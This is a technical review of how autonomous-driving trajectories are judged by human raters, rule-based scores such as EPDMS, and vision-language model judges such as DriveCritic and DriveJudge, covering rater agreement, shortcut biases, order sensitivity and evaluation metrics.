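Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and it can treat ratings of 9 and 10 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 10. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) gives the usual interpretation that values above 0.80 show strong agreement and values from 0.67 to 0.80 show acceptable agreement.

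### How much people disagree about driving

Betschinske and Peters had three people with a background in automotive engineering use a five-point scale to judge 204 events in which a simulated emergency-braking system would have braked. All three gave the same answer about whether the system was right to intervene in 73.0% of events, and alpha was 0.697. The raters saw only overhead replays, with no camera views, which probably lowered their agreement.

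The raters saw how a rule-based method classified each event, then said whether they agreed with the classification. All three gave the same answer even more often, for 76.0% of events, but alpha was only 0.120. Almost all the answers were "strongly agree", so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

Some differences between raters are plain mistakes. In 38 other events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which the three raters had been told to flag. Individual raters flagged between 50% and 97% of these events, and all three missed the same one.

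*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study that used ordinary drivers. It showed 65 annotators pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable, collecting 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers trained several models to predict the crowd's preference from how badly each drive broke 14 hand-written rules. The table gives the results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and was the most accurate of the models reported in detail. The first column converts the paper's agreement measure into the share of annotators on the majority side.

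| Annotators who chose the preferred drive | Pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% |

The annotators were close to unanimous on fewer than half of the pairs. On about a fifth of the pairs, at least 30% of annotators preferred the less popular drive. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall verdict on 84.1% of pairs, only slightly more than the random forest's 82.3%. A rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare.

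Agreement with some annotators was not always a good sign. In one pair, one drive hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 5 preferred the drive that hit the pedestrian, and so did the random forest. The rulebook got this pair right because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as the worst violation. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, so some of those 5 annotators may not have noticed that the drive hit a pedestrian.

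Training can make raters more consistent. Three researchers on Sun, Zheng and colleagues' project agreed on 79.31% of scenes when they looked for added threats, with a kappa of 0.71 (Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters). Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent, and found it hard to work out the car's motion from a path drawn on camera images. Two of the researchers had also been inconsistent at first, but improved after the team added more examples to the instructions. Such training removes misunderstandings, but it also teaches raters the project's own idea of what counts as a threat, so higher agreement doesn't prove that their verdicts are closer to those of other experts or the public.

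### How disagreement limits a judge's measured accuracy

A judge that always picks the drive most people prefer would score about 83% on *The Reasonable Crowd* if it were tested against the answers of one randomly chosen annotator. This estimate uses the middle of each band in the table. The other 17% would be cases where the annotator disagreed with the majority. A judge that scored 90% on the same test would have learned that annotator's own habits as well as the general preference.

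This matters because many projects can't afford 24 opinions per pair. Song and colleagues even used GPT-5 to label some of DriveCritic's training pairs. Taking the majority verdict of several raters helps, but adding raters reduces errors only slowly when opinion is nearly even. If 55% of all drivers prefer one drive, a panel of three will favour the other 43% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so 31% of the time.

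Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem. If two raters each misjudge 10% of drives, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of drives. A perfect judge tested against either rater would score 90%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would score 82% if its errors were also independent.

The effect on false passes can be larger. In a test set with 252 labelled failures, if raters had applied 25 of those labels by mistake, a perfect judge would appear to let through 10% of the bad driving. If raters instead overlooked 25 real failures, a judge that caught them would appear to raise 25 false alarms, while a judge that had learned to overlook them too would score better. Measures of agreement can't reveal mistakes that all the raters share, like the overlap that all three engineers missed.

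Some developers remove disputed scenes before testing. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained two small vision-language models to detect added threats, and each was right on 72% of the full test set. Without the scenes on which the three researchers disagreed, the smaller model reached 92.9% and the larger one 100%. The team concluded that much of the remaining error came from ambiguous labels. That is plausible, but scenes that people find difficult may also be difficult for a model, and the random forest's results would fit either explanation. The judge will still encounter such scenes in use. The filtered test set also seems to have been tiny, since 13 right answers out of 14 would give 92.9%.

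### Scenes with more than one right answer

Raters can also disagree because both options are fine. If one car creeps forward at a junction and another waits, and both are safe, asking which is better forces people to invent a preference. Sun and colleagues removed pairs like this from DriveCritic's data before using it to test DriveJudge.

Another solution is to let raters give more than one answer. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added unusual objects to images of 29 road scenes and asked three reviewers for every acceptable response, such as slowing down and moving slightly right. A model's answer is correct if it is in the agreed set. The reviewers independently gave identical sets for 78.5% of 1,768 images, even though one extra action counted as a disagreement. Agreement was lowest for road hazards such as potholes and oil spills, where the sets differed for 35.6% of images,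 often because reviewers disagreed on whether to stay in the lane, steer round the hazard or stop.

Alpha was 0.825 over all the images but only 0.692 for road hazards. The overall figure is higher than the alpha for any of the five object categories. Pooling the categories raises the disagreement expected by chance, because a fallen tree and a plastic bag call for very different responses. An alpha for a whole dataset can therefore make the labels for its hardest scenes look more reliable than they are.

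Forcing a single answer can also lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that did best when they compared single answers, as is usual, performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments with several reasonable ratings. Their explanation would apply to driving too. People forced to choose between creeping and waiting may usually pick waiting. A judge that also favors waiting will agree with them on those pairs, and can score higher than a judge that is better at spotting dangerous driving.

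Tang and colleagues had their three reviewers settle disputes over which actions were acceptable by going through all 380 disputed images one action at a time, checking each action against the road space and the surrounding traffic. Accepting every action that any reviewer listed would have let one careless reviewer make an unsafe swerve count as correct, while accepting only the actions that all three listed would have penalised reasonable driving.

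## Models that choose the better of two trajectories

Raters who compare two trajectories don't have to agree on what a score of 8 means. One may give an 8 to any safe trajectory and another only to excellent ones, but both can prefer the same trajectory. Comparison also suits many driving decisions because, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out, the question is often which of several feasible trajectories is most appropriate.

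The best-controlled evidence that comparison makes people more consistent comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5, with five experts for each of three categories. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, though agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing image captions was also faster than rating them.

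Comparing trajectories doesn't help if raters can't see the difference that matters. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories on simplified overhead maps. Everyone rejected a trajectory that hit a car, but 7 of the 20 who answered another question chose one that hit a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues suspect the cyclist was hard to see. In two pairs where both trajectories were safe and differed mainly in how close they ended to the target, the vote split 15 to 6.

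### The pairs in DriveCritic

DriveCritic, published in October 2025, is a learned judge that chooses between two trajectories. Song and colleagues used pairs because there is no widely accepted way to grade trade-offs such as moving slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle. Their dataset has 5,730 pairs from NAVSIM, 4,564 for training and 1,166 for testing. Each pair contains the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a large fixed library. They selected the pairs using lane keeping and progress, the two EPDMS checks on which human drivers scored lowest on average.

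| Type of pair | Human drive | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | Fails lane keeping, progress at least 0.88 | Passes lane keeping, progress at least 0.2 lower |
| Mirror pair | Passes lane keeping, progress at most 0.75 | Fails lane keeping, progress at least 0.2 higher |
| Progress only | Progress at most 0.75 | Progress at least 0.2 higher |

Both trajectories get full marks on all the other checks. The first two types together make up the lane-progress case, which has 3,289 pairs. The progress-only case has 2,441.

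The mirror pairs are meant to block a shortcut. In the first type of pair, the human trajectory is always the one that leaves its lane, and it is usually the correct choice. A model could therefore do well by always choosing the trajectory that leaves its lane, without taking the road into account. In a mirror pair, the human trajectory stays in its lane, so this shortcut usually gives the wrong answer. The published totals combine mirror pairs with ordinary ones, so it is unclear how heavily the test penalises the shortcut.

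The paper's main author labelled the whole test set and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. The human drive won 608 of the 663 lane-progress pairs (91.7%) and 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs (60.4%).

Song and colleagues labelled the training pairs automatically. They marked the human drive as better in all 2,626 lane-progress pairs and had GPT-5 label the 1,938 progress-only pairs, using instructions based on the author's guidelines. With these instructions, GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of test pairs. If both methods were as accurate on the training pairs as on the test pairs, about 12% of the training labels were wrong by the author's standard.

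### What the model sees and how it learns

Song and colleagues built DriveCritic on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its input has four parts:

- a single image that joins the views from three forward-facing cameras
- an overhead view of the road and nearby road users, with the two trajectories drawn separately
- the car's speed, acceleration and driving command
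- the lane-keeping and progress scores from EPDMS

The model reasons in text and then chooses trajectory A or B. It isn't given video, so it may misjudge a scene with a changing traffic light, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A still image also can't show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is waiting or about to step out. The model can get even static facts wrong. In an example from Sun and colleagues, it overlooked a vehicle blocking the road, assumed that both trajectories passed the lane-keeping check, and chose the wrong one.

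DriveCritic was first trained to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. GPT-5 was given 1,100 of the training pairs with their labels and wrote reasoning that led to each label, so its reasoning justified a verdict it had been given. DriveCritic's explanations may be justifications of the same kind, which makes a plausible explanation weak evidence that the verdict is right.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight responses to each pair. Each response earned a reward for choosing the labelled trajectory and for using the required format. Training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. If three of the eight chose the labelled trajectory and all eight had the right format, those three became more likely and the other five less likely.

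Accuracy on the test set was 48.0% before training, 64.5% after imitation, and 76.0% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave only 46.4%. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm made little difference, since an older one reached 75.0%, about 12 fewer correct pairs out of 1,166.

### Results on the test pairs

Song and colleagues compared DriveCritic with EPDMS, three general-purpose models and a conventional classifier. The classifier used an image-recognition network to process the camera and overhead views, and they trained it on the same dataset as DriveCritic. The project's website lists different scores from the paper for every method except DriveCritic.

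| Judge | Trained on these pairs | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | No | 41.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 48.0% | 53.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | No | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | No | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| Conventional classifier | Yes | 64.8% | 63.1% |
| DriveCritic | Yes | 76.0% | 76.0% |

DriveCritic ranks first in both sources, leading GPT-5 by 20.8 points in the paper and 15.1 on the website. EPDMS scores below 50% because of how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. When two trajectories differ only in progress, EPDMS always prefers the faster one, so it agrees with the author on only 199 of 503 such pairs. This doesn't mean that EPDMS is worse than guessing on ordinary driving, and DriveCritic's 76.0% may not carry over there either.

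Newer models have replaced the general models in the table. Sun and colleagues tested one, Gemini 3.1, on 862 of the test pairs. It scored 55.45%, which suggests that a newer model isn't enough by itself, although Gemini 3.1 is no longer the latest. Better instructions may help more. GPT-5 scored 55.2% with DriveCritic's prompt but 82% with the instructions based on the author's guidelines. The 82% probably covers only the progress-only pairs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fair test would still give general models the same written guidelines as the person whose verdicts they have to match.

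### Swapping A and B

A judge should choose the same trajectory whether it is labelled A or B. Song and colleagues ran every test pair a second time with the order swapped, and DriveCritic chose the same trajectory both times in 81.8% of pairs. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both runs (76.0% and 76.5%), so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the inconsistent choices.

These figures also show how often the model was right in both orders. When it changed its mind, which happened in 18.2% of pairs, it was right once and wrong once. Adding the two accuracies therefore counts each of those pairs once, and each pair that it got right both times twice. If x is the share of pairs it got right in both orders:

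2x + 18.2% = 76.0% + 76.5%

x ≈ 67%

The same calculation works for the other models in the test:

| Model | Accuracy before and after the swap | Same choice both times | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0%, 48.7% | 74.9% | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after imitation | 64.5%, 64.9% | 78.0% | 54% | 24% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0%, 76.5% | 81.8% | 67% | 15% |
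| Conventional classifier | 64.8%, 61.3% | 55.8% | 41% | 15% |

The untrained model chose the same trajectory in both presentation orders on three quarters of the pairs, even though its accuracy was no better than guessing, so a stable verdict isn't necessarily correct. Stability is still useful for deciding which pairs need human review. If developers ran DriveCritic in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same, about 82% of those would be correct, and people could review the 18% of pairs where the verdict changed.

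Some of the changed verdicts may come from randomness in the model's answers rather than the order of the trajectories. Running each pair twice in the same order would show how often verdicts change through randomness alone. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of written answers 50 times each, in varying order. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

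Newer models are also sensitive to order. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to compare images produced by different computer-vision methods. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the same image in every order on only 64.7% of questions. Some questions had three or four options, which makes this a harder test than DriveCritic's. *VisionQ* also replaced specific questions, such as which image was sharper, with "Which output is better overall?" The six models tested this way kept 86–97% of their accuracy, so their answers probably depended little on the specific question. A driving judge that is asked which trajectory is safer might likewise choose the one that looks better overall.

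### Would "prefer the human" do as well?

A judge that always chose the human drive would be right on 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78.2%, slightly more than DriveCritic's 76.0%. Average displacement error would get the same score, because it measures distance from the human drive, which is zero for the human drive itself. The comparison is a little unfair to DriveCritic, which isn't given the information about which trajectory is the human's, but it shows that a judge with that information can beat DriveCritic on this test without using anything else about the scene.

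Mirror pairs don't prevent this, because the human drive is usually preferred in those too. DriveCritic could also sometimes identify the human's trajectory. In progress-only pairs, the human's trajectory is always the slower one, and the model receives both progress scores. In lane-progress pairs, the selection thresholds can reveal which trajectory is the human's. For example, a trajectory that leaves its lane and has a progress score of 0.80 can't be the human's, because a human drive that fails lane keeping is included only if its progress score is at least 0.88.

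There is no direct evidence that DriveCritic uses these clues, but its training rewarded choosing the human drive in every lane-progress pair. Testing it on pairs in which neither trajectory is human would be a good check. It would also be closer to how developers would use such a judge, since they would often compare two planners.

Song and colleagues didn't measure how often a second expert would agree with the author's labels, so it is unclear how close 76.0% comes to human performance. The nearest thing to a second opinion comes from Sun and colleagues, who removed 304 test pairs (26%) as ambiguous, even though the author had already discarded unclear cases. Displacement error, which always chooses the human drive, scored 70.53% on the remaining 862 pairs. The human drive therefore won 608 of those pairs, compared with 912 before the removal, so it had won all 304 of the removed pairs.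 It had also won exactly 304 progress-only pairs, which suggests that those are the pairs Sun and colleagues removed.

The filter therefore seems to have removed all 304 progress-only pairs in which the author preferred the slower human drive, and kept all 199 in which the author preferred the faster alternative. The EPDMS results support this. EPDMS got all 304 of the removed pairs wrong, so removing them would raise its score from 41.4% to 56.0%, close to the 56.5% that Sun and colleagues report.

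If this is right, the smaller test no longer measures whether a judge can tell when slowing down is sensible, because the faster trajectory wins every progress-only pair. A rule that chooses the human drive in lane-progress pairs and the faster trajectory in the rest would score 93.6%. On the same 862 pairs, DriveCritic scored 76.3% and DriveJudge, the newer judge from Sun and colleagues, scored 82.8%.

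### Better does not mean safe

DriveCritic's test set can't show whether the model would detect a crash, because both trajectories in every pair had full marks under the rules for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

Even a judge that always picks the better of two trajectories can't establish that its choice is safe. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a driving model on a full-size electric van in *Keep or Roll Back?*. The main route was 144 m long and had a left curve. They measured how far the van got before the safety driver intervened or the drive otherwise ended, for example in a stall. The newer version got further into the curve in all six pairs of drives, but neither version completed it. A judge could correctly prefer the newer version every time even though the van couldn't drive the whole route.

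*VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick preferred trajectories, then uses them to fine-tune a motion-forecasting model. If all the candidates are dangerous, the least dangerous one still becomes the preferred example.

A forced choice can also exaggerate small differences. The models in Yagubyan's study often picked a winner even though their separate scores for the answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, swayed language models more when they compared answers than when they scored them. Comparison may make model judges easier to mislead even if it makes human raters more reliable, though both studies used text.

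One way to turn a preference into a pass or fail is to compare each new trajectory with one that people have already judged barely acceptable. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with paintings, using those whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points to convert rankings into scores from 1 to 5. This would be harder for driving, because trajectories are comparable only within the same scene, so each scene would need its own reference. The judge would also probably be least reliable for trajectories near the pass mark, because they would be nearly equal in quality to the reference.

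## Models that decide which rules apply to a scene

DriveCritic picks the better of two trajectories but doesn't determine whether either one is acceptable. DriveJudge, which Sun and colleagues at Nvidia published in June 2026, scores one drive at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) selects which hand-written rules should count in the scene. Ordinary code then computes those rules, and a formula turns the results into a score between 0 and 1.

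### Seven switches and a formula

The VLM receives four frames in time order. Each frame puts the front camera view next to an overhead map, with the car's four-second trajectory drawn on both. The model labels each of seven rules "Useful" or "Questionable". The prompt instructs it to judge only whether the rule is useful for evaluating the scene, not whether the drive breaks it. It also includes a warning that some rules can be too strict, such as lane keeping in a construction zone.

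DriveJudge uses seven rules simplified from EPDMS: collision, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. It has one switch for comfort, where EPDMS has two comfort checks. It has no switch for traffic lights because it has no traffic-light rule.

Let g be 1 if a rule is on and 0 if it is off, s the rule's score, and w its weight. Then:

score = ∏ (g·s + 1 − g) × (Σ g·w·s) / (Σ g·w)

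The product covers collision, drivable area and driving direction, and the sums cover the other four rules. Switching off a rule in the product replaces its score with 1, so the rule no longer affects the result. Switching off an averaged rule removes its weight from both sums, so the remaining averaged rules count for more.

Under EPDMS, the car that moved over for a stopped vehicle scored 14/16, and the one that stayed in its lane and hesitated scored 14.5/16. Suppose the VLM switches off lane keeping, and the comfort switch carries the full 4 points of the two EPDMS comfort checks. The first car then scores 14/14, or 1, and the second scores 12.5/14, or 0.89, so the first now ranks higher. If comfort were worth only 2 points, the second car would score 10.5/12, or 0.875, and still rank below the first. In a real example from Sun and colleagues, a car entered the opposite lane to avoid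 a construction zone. EPDMS penalised it heavily, while DriveJudge gave it 1.00.

The human filter that Cao and colleagues added to EPDMS also turns rules off, but only when a human driver broke them in the same scene. DriveJudge doesn't need a human recording for comparison, which matters for judging a fleet because nobody has recorded a human driving through the same situation.

DriveJudge can correct the rules' false alarms, but even better training can't make it catch bad driving that all seven rules miss. A drive that passes every rule scores 1 whichever rules are switched on. One of the drives that the annotators called unreasonable goes straight through a red light. If a car did that without breaking any of the seven rules, DriveJudge would score it 1.

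### Can the collision rule be switched off?

While the collision rule is on, an at-fault collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0, so good progress and comfort can't make up for it. But the VLM can switch this rule off like any other, and the rule then no longer penalizes a crash. The prompt says that collisions should always be critical when road users or obstacles are in view, but neither the formula nor the answer format enforces this.

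Protection against near misses is weaker, because time to collision is only one part of the average. With every rule on and the weights used above, a car that fails only the time-to-collision rule scores 11/16 (0.69), which is higher than the 10/16 (0.63) for a car that endangers nobody but fails lane keeping and comfort.

The training labels can teach the VLM to ignore collisions. When annotators called a drive reasonable but the code had found a collision, Sun and colleagues labelled the collision rule as off. This makes sense if the code was wrong, for example because the recorded outline of a parked car was too large. Human drivers rarely crash, so many of the collisions in these recordings are probably errors of that kind. But the model may also learn to switch the rule off when a collision is real.

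*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier, more cautious combination of model and rules. It used a VLM to help label nearly 30,000 driving scenarios as aggressive, normal or conservative. These labels change how its score treats comfort, progress and time to collision, but the rules on collisions and road boundaries stay the same for every style. A drive was labelled aggressive if either the VLM or a rule-based method classified it that way, but conservative only if both did. DriveJudge could similarly ignore a collision only when a second method confirmed that it was a measurement error.

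### Learning seven switches from one verdict

Sun and colleagues' annotators labelled about 5,100 of the 33,577 two-second windows (15.3%) as failures. Reasonable and unreasonable drives can break the same rules. In one reasonable drive, the vehicle crosses a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, while in one of the failures, the vehicle stays in the oncoming lane too long.

A yes-or-no verdict on a drive doesn't show which rules should have counted, so Sun and colleagues inferred them. If the drive was reasonable, they labelled rules with low scores as off and the rest as on. If it failed, they labelled all seven rules as on. A low score meant below 0.5 for progress, 0.7 for lane keeping, and 0.9 for collision and time to collision. A reasonable drive with a progress score of 0.4 therefore trains the model to ignore progress.

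They chose these thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one whose final scores best matched the human verdicts. The scores matched 93.8% of the verdicts, even though these switches were set with knowledge of the verdict. If the remaining 6.2% were all failures that still scored well, they would make up about 40% of the failures in the dataset. The true share is probably lower, since some of the mismatches may be reasonable drives that scored badly.

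The labels also don't match the question in the prompt. Suppose two cars reach the same parked lorry. The first moves out of its lane, the second waits behind the lorry, and annotators find both drives reasonable. Lane keeping is then labelled "off" for the first car and "on" for the second, although the scene is the same. If a third car moves out and then passes too close to a cyclist, its drive is a failure, so lane keeping stays "on" even though leaving the lane was justified.

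So the VLM learns to predict whether people would forgive a violation, although it is prompted to judge whether the rule suits the scene. When it marks lane keeping as questionable, the label may show little more than that the drive looked acceptable. Sun and colleagues present DriveJudge as interpretable, and readers can trace every measurement to code. The decision to ignore a measurement is harder to check, because the VLM is prompted for seven labels but not for reasons.

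In the first of two training stages, supervised fine-tuning, the VLM learns to reproduce the inferred switches. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version eventually got all seven switches right in close to 90% of validation windows. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer is "everything on", which it is for every failure and for every reasonable drive without a low score.

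The second stage is reinforcement learning on DriveCritic's training pairs. The model tries eight sets of switches and earns a reward for each set whose scores rank the two trajectories in the same order as the label. This lets the model learn from preferences without anyone specifying the correct switches.

### Results on single drives

Sun and colleagues report AUC and average precision on failures for the test set of 1,083 windows. They calculate average precision by sorting the drives from worst score to best, working out at each failure what share of the drives so far are failures, and averaging those shares. Guessing gives an average precision of about 23%, the share of failures in the test set.

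| Judge | AUC | Average precision on failures |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 26.3% |
| Trained classifier without a VLM | 58.4% | 33.3% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% | 59.0% |

EPDMS is only a little better than guessing at finding failures. DriveJudge is much better, though when it compares an acceptable drive with a failed one, it still scores the failed drive higher about one time in five. The untrained GPT-5.4 does worse than EPDMS, with an AUC of 48.6%.

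The choice of windows puts EPDMS at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues looked for human driving that the rules penalized, so the test contains many justified violations that fixed rules can't distinguish from real failures. In ordinary traffic, most acceptable drives break no rules, and EPDMS could probably separate them from failures more easily. Difficult cases are a sensible test for a judge meant to correct the rules, but the 21-point lead in AUC doesn't show how much better DriveJudge would be across a whole fleet.

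The test also contains only human failures, such as cutting a corner through the oncoming lane or creeping too close to pedestrians. An automated driving system can fail in other ways, such as braking for an object that isn't there, and a judge that does well on human mistakes can still miss those failures.

### Asking the model for a score directly

Using a VLM without rules would be simpler. Sun and colleagues tested this by prompting the VLM to describe the scene and give a score from 0 to 1. They also replaced the VLM with a simple classifier that works on image features.

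| Judge | Trained on the labelled windows | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VLM gives a score | No | 50.1% |
| VLM chooses rules | No | 56.1% |
| Classifier gives a verdict | Yes | 58.4% |
| Classifier chooses rules | Yes | 55.1% |
| VLM gives a score | Yes | 68.7% |
| VLM chooses rules | Yes | 78.0% |

Training improved direct scoring by 18.6 points, and choosing rules added another 9.3. Choosing rules helped only with a capable, trained model. The untrained VLM and the simple classifier both got a lower AUC than EPDMS, which never turns a rule off because of the scene. The differences are small, but they suggest that turning rules off poorly is no better than not turning them off based on the scene.

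Sun and colleagues attribute the 9.3 points to the VLM's weak spatial precision. In one example, the direct scorer overlooked a lane-keeping violation during a left turn, while DriveJudge gave the drive 0.70. Another possible explanation is that DriveJudge has exact measurements that the direct scorer lacks. A fairer comparison would give the direct scorer the seven rule scores as text and train it on the same verdicts. If it then matched DriveJudge, the measurements would explain the gain and the switches would be unnecessary. A model that used only the rule scores would also be a useful comparison, since the random forest in *The Reasonable Crowd* predicted human preferences fairly well from rule violations alone.

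Direct scoring has the same weakness in other tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, had VLMs judge trajectories in 5,000 NAVSIM samples, using rule calculations as the correct answers for collisions and road boundaries. Untrained open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were right about collisions 30–64% of the time, while a specially trained model with 1 billion parameters reached 80.6%. Besides poor spatial precision, missing information may contribute to the errors, because the model receives a single image from the front camera, while the rule code uses the other road users' later movements.

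Chen and colleagues also used their model to choose among four trajectories from the same planner. This raised the planner's average score from 90.3 to 90.5 out of 100, whereas always choosing the best one would have raised it to 93.0. Apparently, the model could identify many bad trajectories but was not much help in choosing among good ones.

The evidence for training is more encouraging in robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 general models with models trained to score robots' attempts at tasks. Its trained 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general models.

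General models have also improved since Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4. *Seeking in Space* (November 2026) found that 20 of 23 models tended to underestimate distances, but the strongest were fairly close. With all the necessary views, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were within 25% of the true distance 89% of the time, and its median estimate was about 5% too low. At 10 m, a 5% error is half a metre, which is the entire tolerance of the EPDMS lane-keeping rule. Newer models may be much better at recognising why a car left its lane, but code is still better for measuring how far it strayed.

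### Results on DriveCritic's pairs

DriveJudge chooses between two trajectories by scoring each and picking the one with the higher score. It chose correctly on 82.8% of the 862 pairs that Sun and colleagues kept from DriveCritic's test set, 6.5 percentage points more than DriveCritic.

The results for GPT-5 and the conventional classifier are less reliable. Their accuracies, 55.2% and 64.8%, are exactly the same as in Song and colleagues' earlier paper, even though the test set is a quarter smaller. The figures were probably copied from that paper, so they don't belong in the same ranking as the others.

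The faster trajectory seems to win all 199 remaining progress-only pairs, so DriveJudge can get these right by keeping the progress rule on for both trajectories. If it got them all right, it was right on about 515 (78%) of the 663 pairs that trade lane keeping against progress. EPDMS was right on about 288. Always choosing the human drive would have been right on 608.

Most of DriveJudge's skill on this test came from training on similar pairs. After the first stage, which used thousands of verdicts on single drives, the smaller version, with 2 billion parameters, agreed with DriveCritic's labels on only 58.8% of the test pairs, compared with 56.5% for EPDMS. Reinforcement learning raised this to 80.6%. The first stage still mattered, because reinforcement learning without it raised accuracy only from 56.4% to 56.5%.

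The two papers also describe the training labels differently. Sun and colleagues write that DriveJudge's reward measures agreement with the "human preference label", but Song and colleagues labelled the training pairs automatically. DriveJudge may therefore have learned the same bias towards human drives that DriveCritic could have learned from its training.

The 80.6% is probably slightly too high as well. Sun and colleagues tried five combinations of training settings for the smaller version and apparently used the same 862 pairs to pick the best one. The other four scored between 77.6% and 79.4%.

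### Scoring planners

Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to score eight planners on NAVSIM scenes. Each planner scored about 0.06 higher than under EPDMS, which they take as a sign that fixed rules undervalue reasonable driving. That may be true, but turning off a failed rule raises the score whether or not the violation was justified, and leaving out traffic lights can raise it too. Without human verdicts on these planners' drives, the higher scores don't show which evaluator was right.

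The ranking hardly changed. ZTRS-V2-99 and Hydra-MDP-16384 swapped third and fourth place, and DriveJudge scored them only 0.001 apart. A developer who only wants to know which of these planners is best can get almost the same answer from EPDMS with less computation. DriveJudge would be more useful for finding individual drives to review.

Sun and colleagues list the lack of closed-loop experiments as a main limitation. A judge that agrees with people on short windows may not predict how well a planner drives when its errors can accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that, among NAVSIM's individual checks, progress best predicted closed-loop performance, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collisions. Their sample had only eight planners. Still, a judge that often excuses slow driving could agree better with human raters but predict closed-loop results less well.

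### Other ways to combine models and rules

DriveJudge's switches can't detect a problem that no rule measures. A model can instead add checks while keeping all the existing rules, as Chen and colleagues did for traffic law and for following route commands. Their model scores a trajectory 0 if it runs a red light, 0.5 if it crosses a solid line, and 1 if it does neither. It matched the legality labels on 97.6% of the benchmark, but a larger VLM produced those labels, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people or with the law.

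They also tested the combination in closed loop by training the same planner with different rewards and running it on Bench2Drive. The planner scored 51.4 when the model supplied the whole reward, 55.0 with rules alone, and 57.1 with the rules plus the model's two extra checks. The 2.1-point gain over rules alone is small for a benchmark whose results vary between runs, but it suggests the model was more useful as an addition to the rules than as a replacement.

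*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM more narrowly, to answer factual questions about the scene, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. Written logic uses the answers to decide which parts of the UK Highway Code apply and how strict they should be. For following distance, the logic multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road conditions and the vehicle. If the basic distance is 40 m and the factors are 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for poor visibility, the car must stay 80 m behind the vehicle ahead.

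Dagda and colleagues used these checks to train a planner, and its pass rate on recorded simulator data rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Because the same checks supplied both the training reward and the final result, the improvement doesn't show that people would find the driving more reasonable. The method also depends on the VLM detecting the relevant facts in the scene. If it misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the rule about giving way isn't applied, and a car that fails to yield wrongly passes. A reviewer could find this mistake by comparing the list of facts with the image, whereas in DriveJudge the reviewer would have to work out why the model treated a rule as questionable.

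## How a judge's errors and stability are measured

Sun and colleagues reported AUC and average precision for DriveJudge, while Song and colleagues reported accuracy and the effect of swapping A and B for DriveCritic. Evaluations should include several other tests too, because a bad judge can do well on any single test.

| Test | What it measures | A bad judge that would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether scores rise and fall with the reference scores | One that ranks drives correctly but scores them all close to 3 |
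| Kappa | Whether verdicts match the raters' more often than chance | One that shares the raters' mistakes |
| Precision on failures | Share of flagged drives that are bad | One that flags a single obvious crash |
| Recall on failures | Share of bad drives that it flags | One that flags everything |
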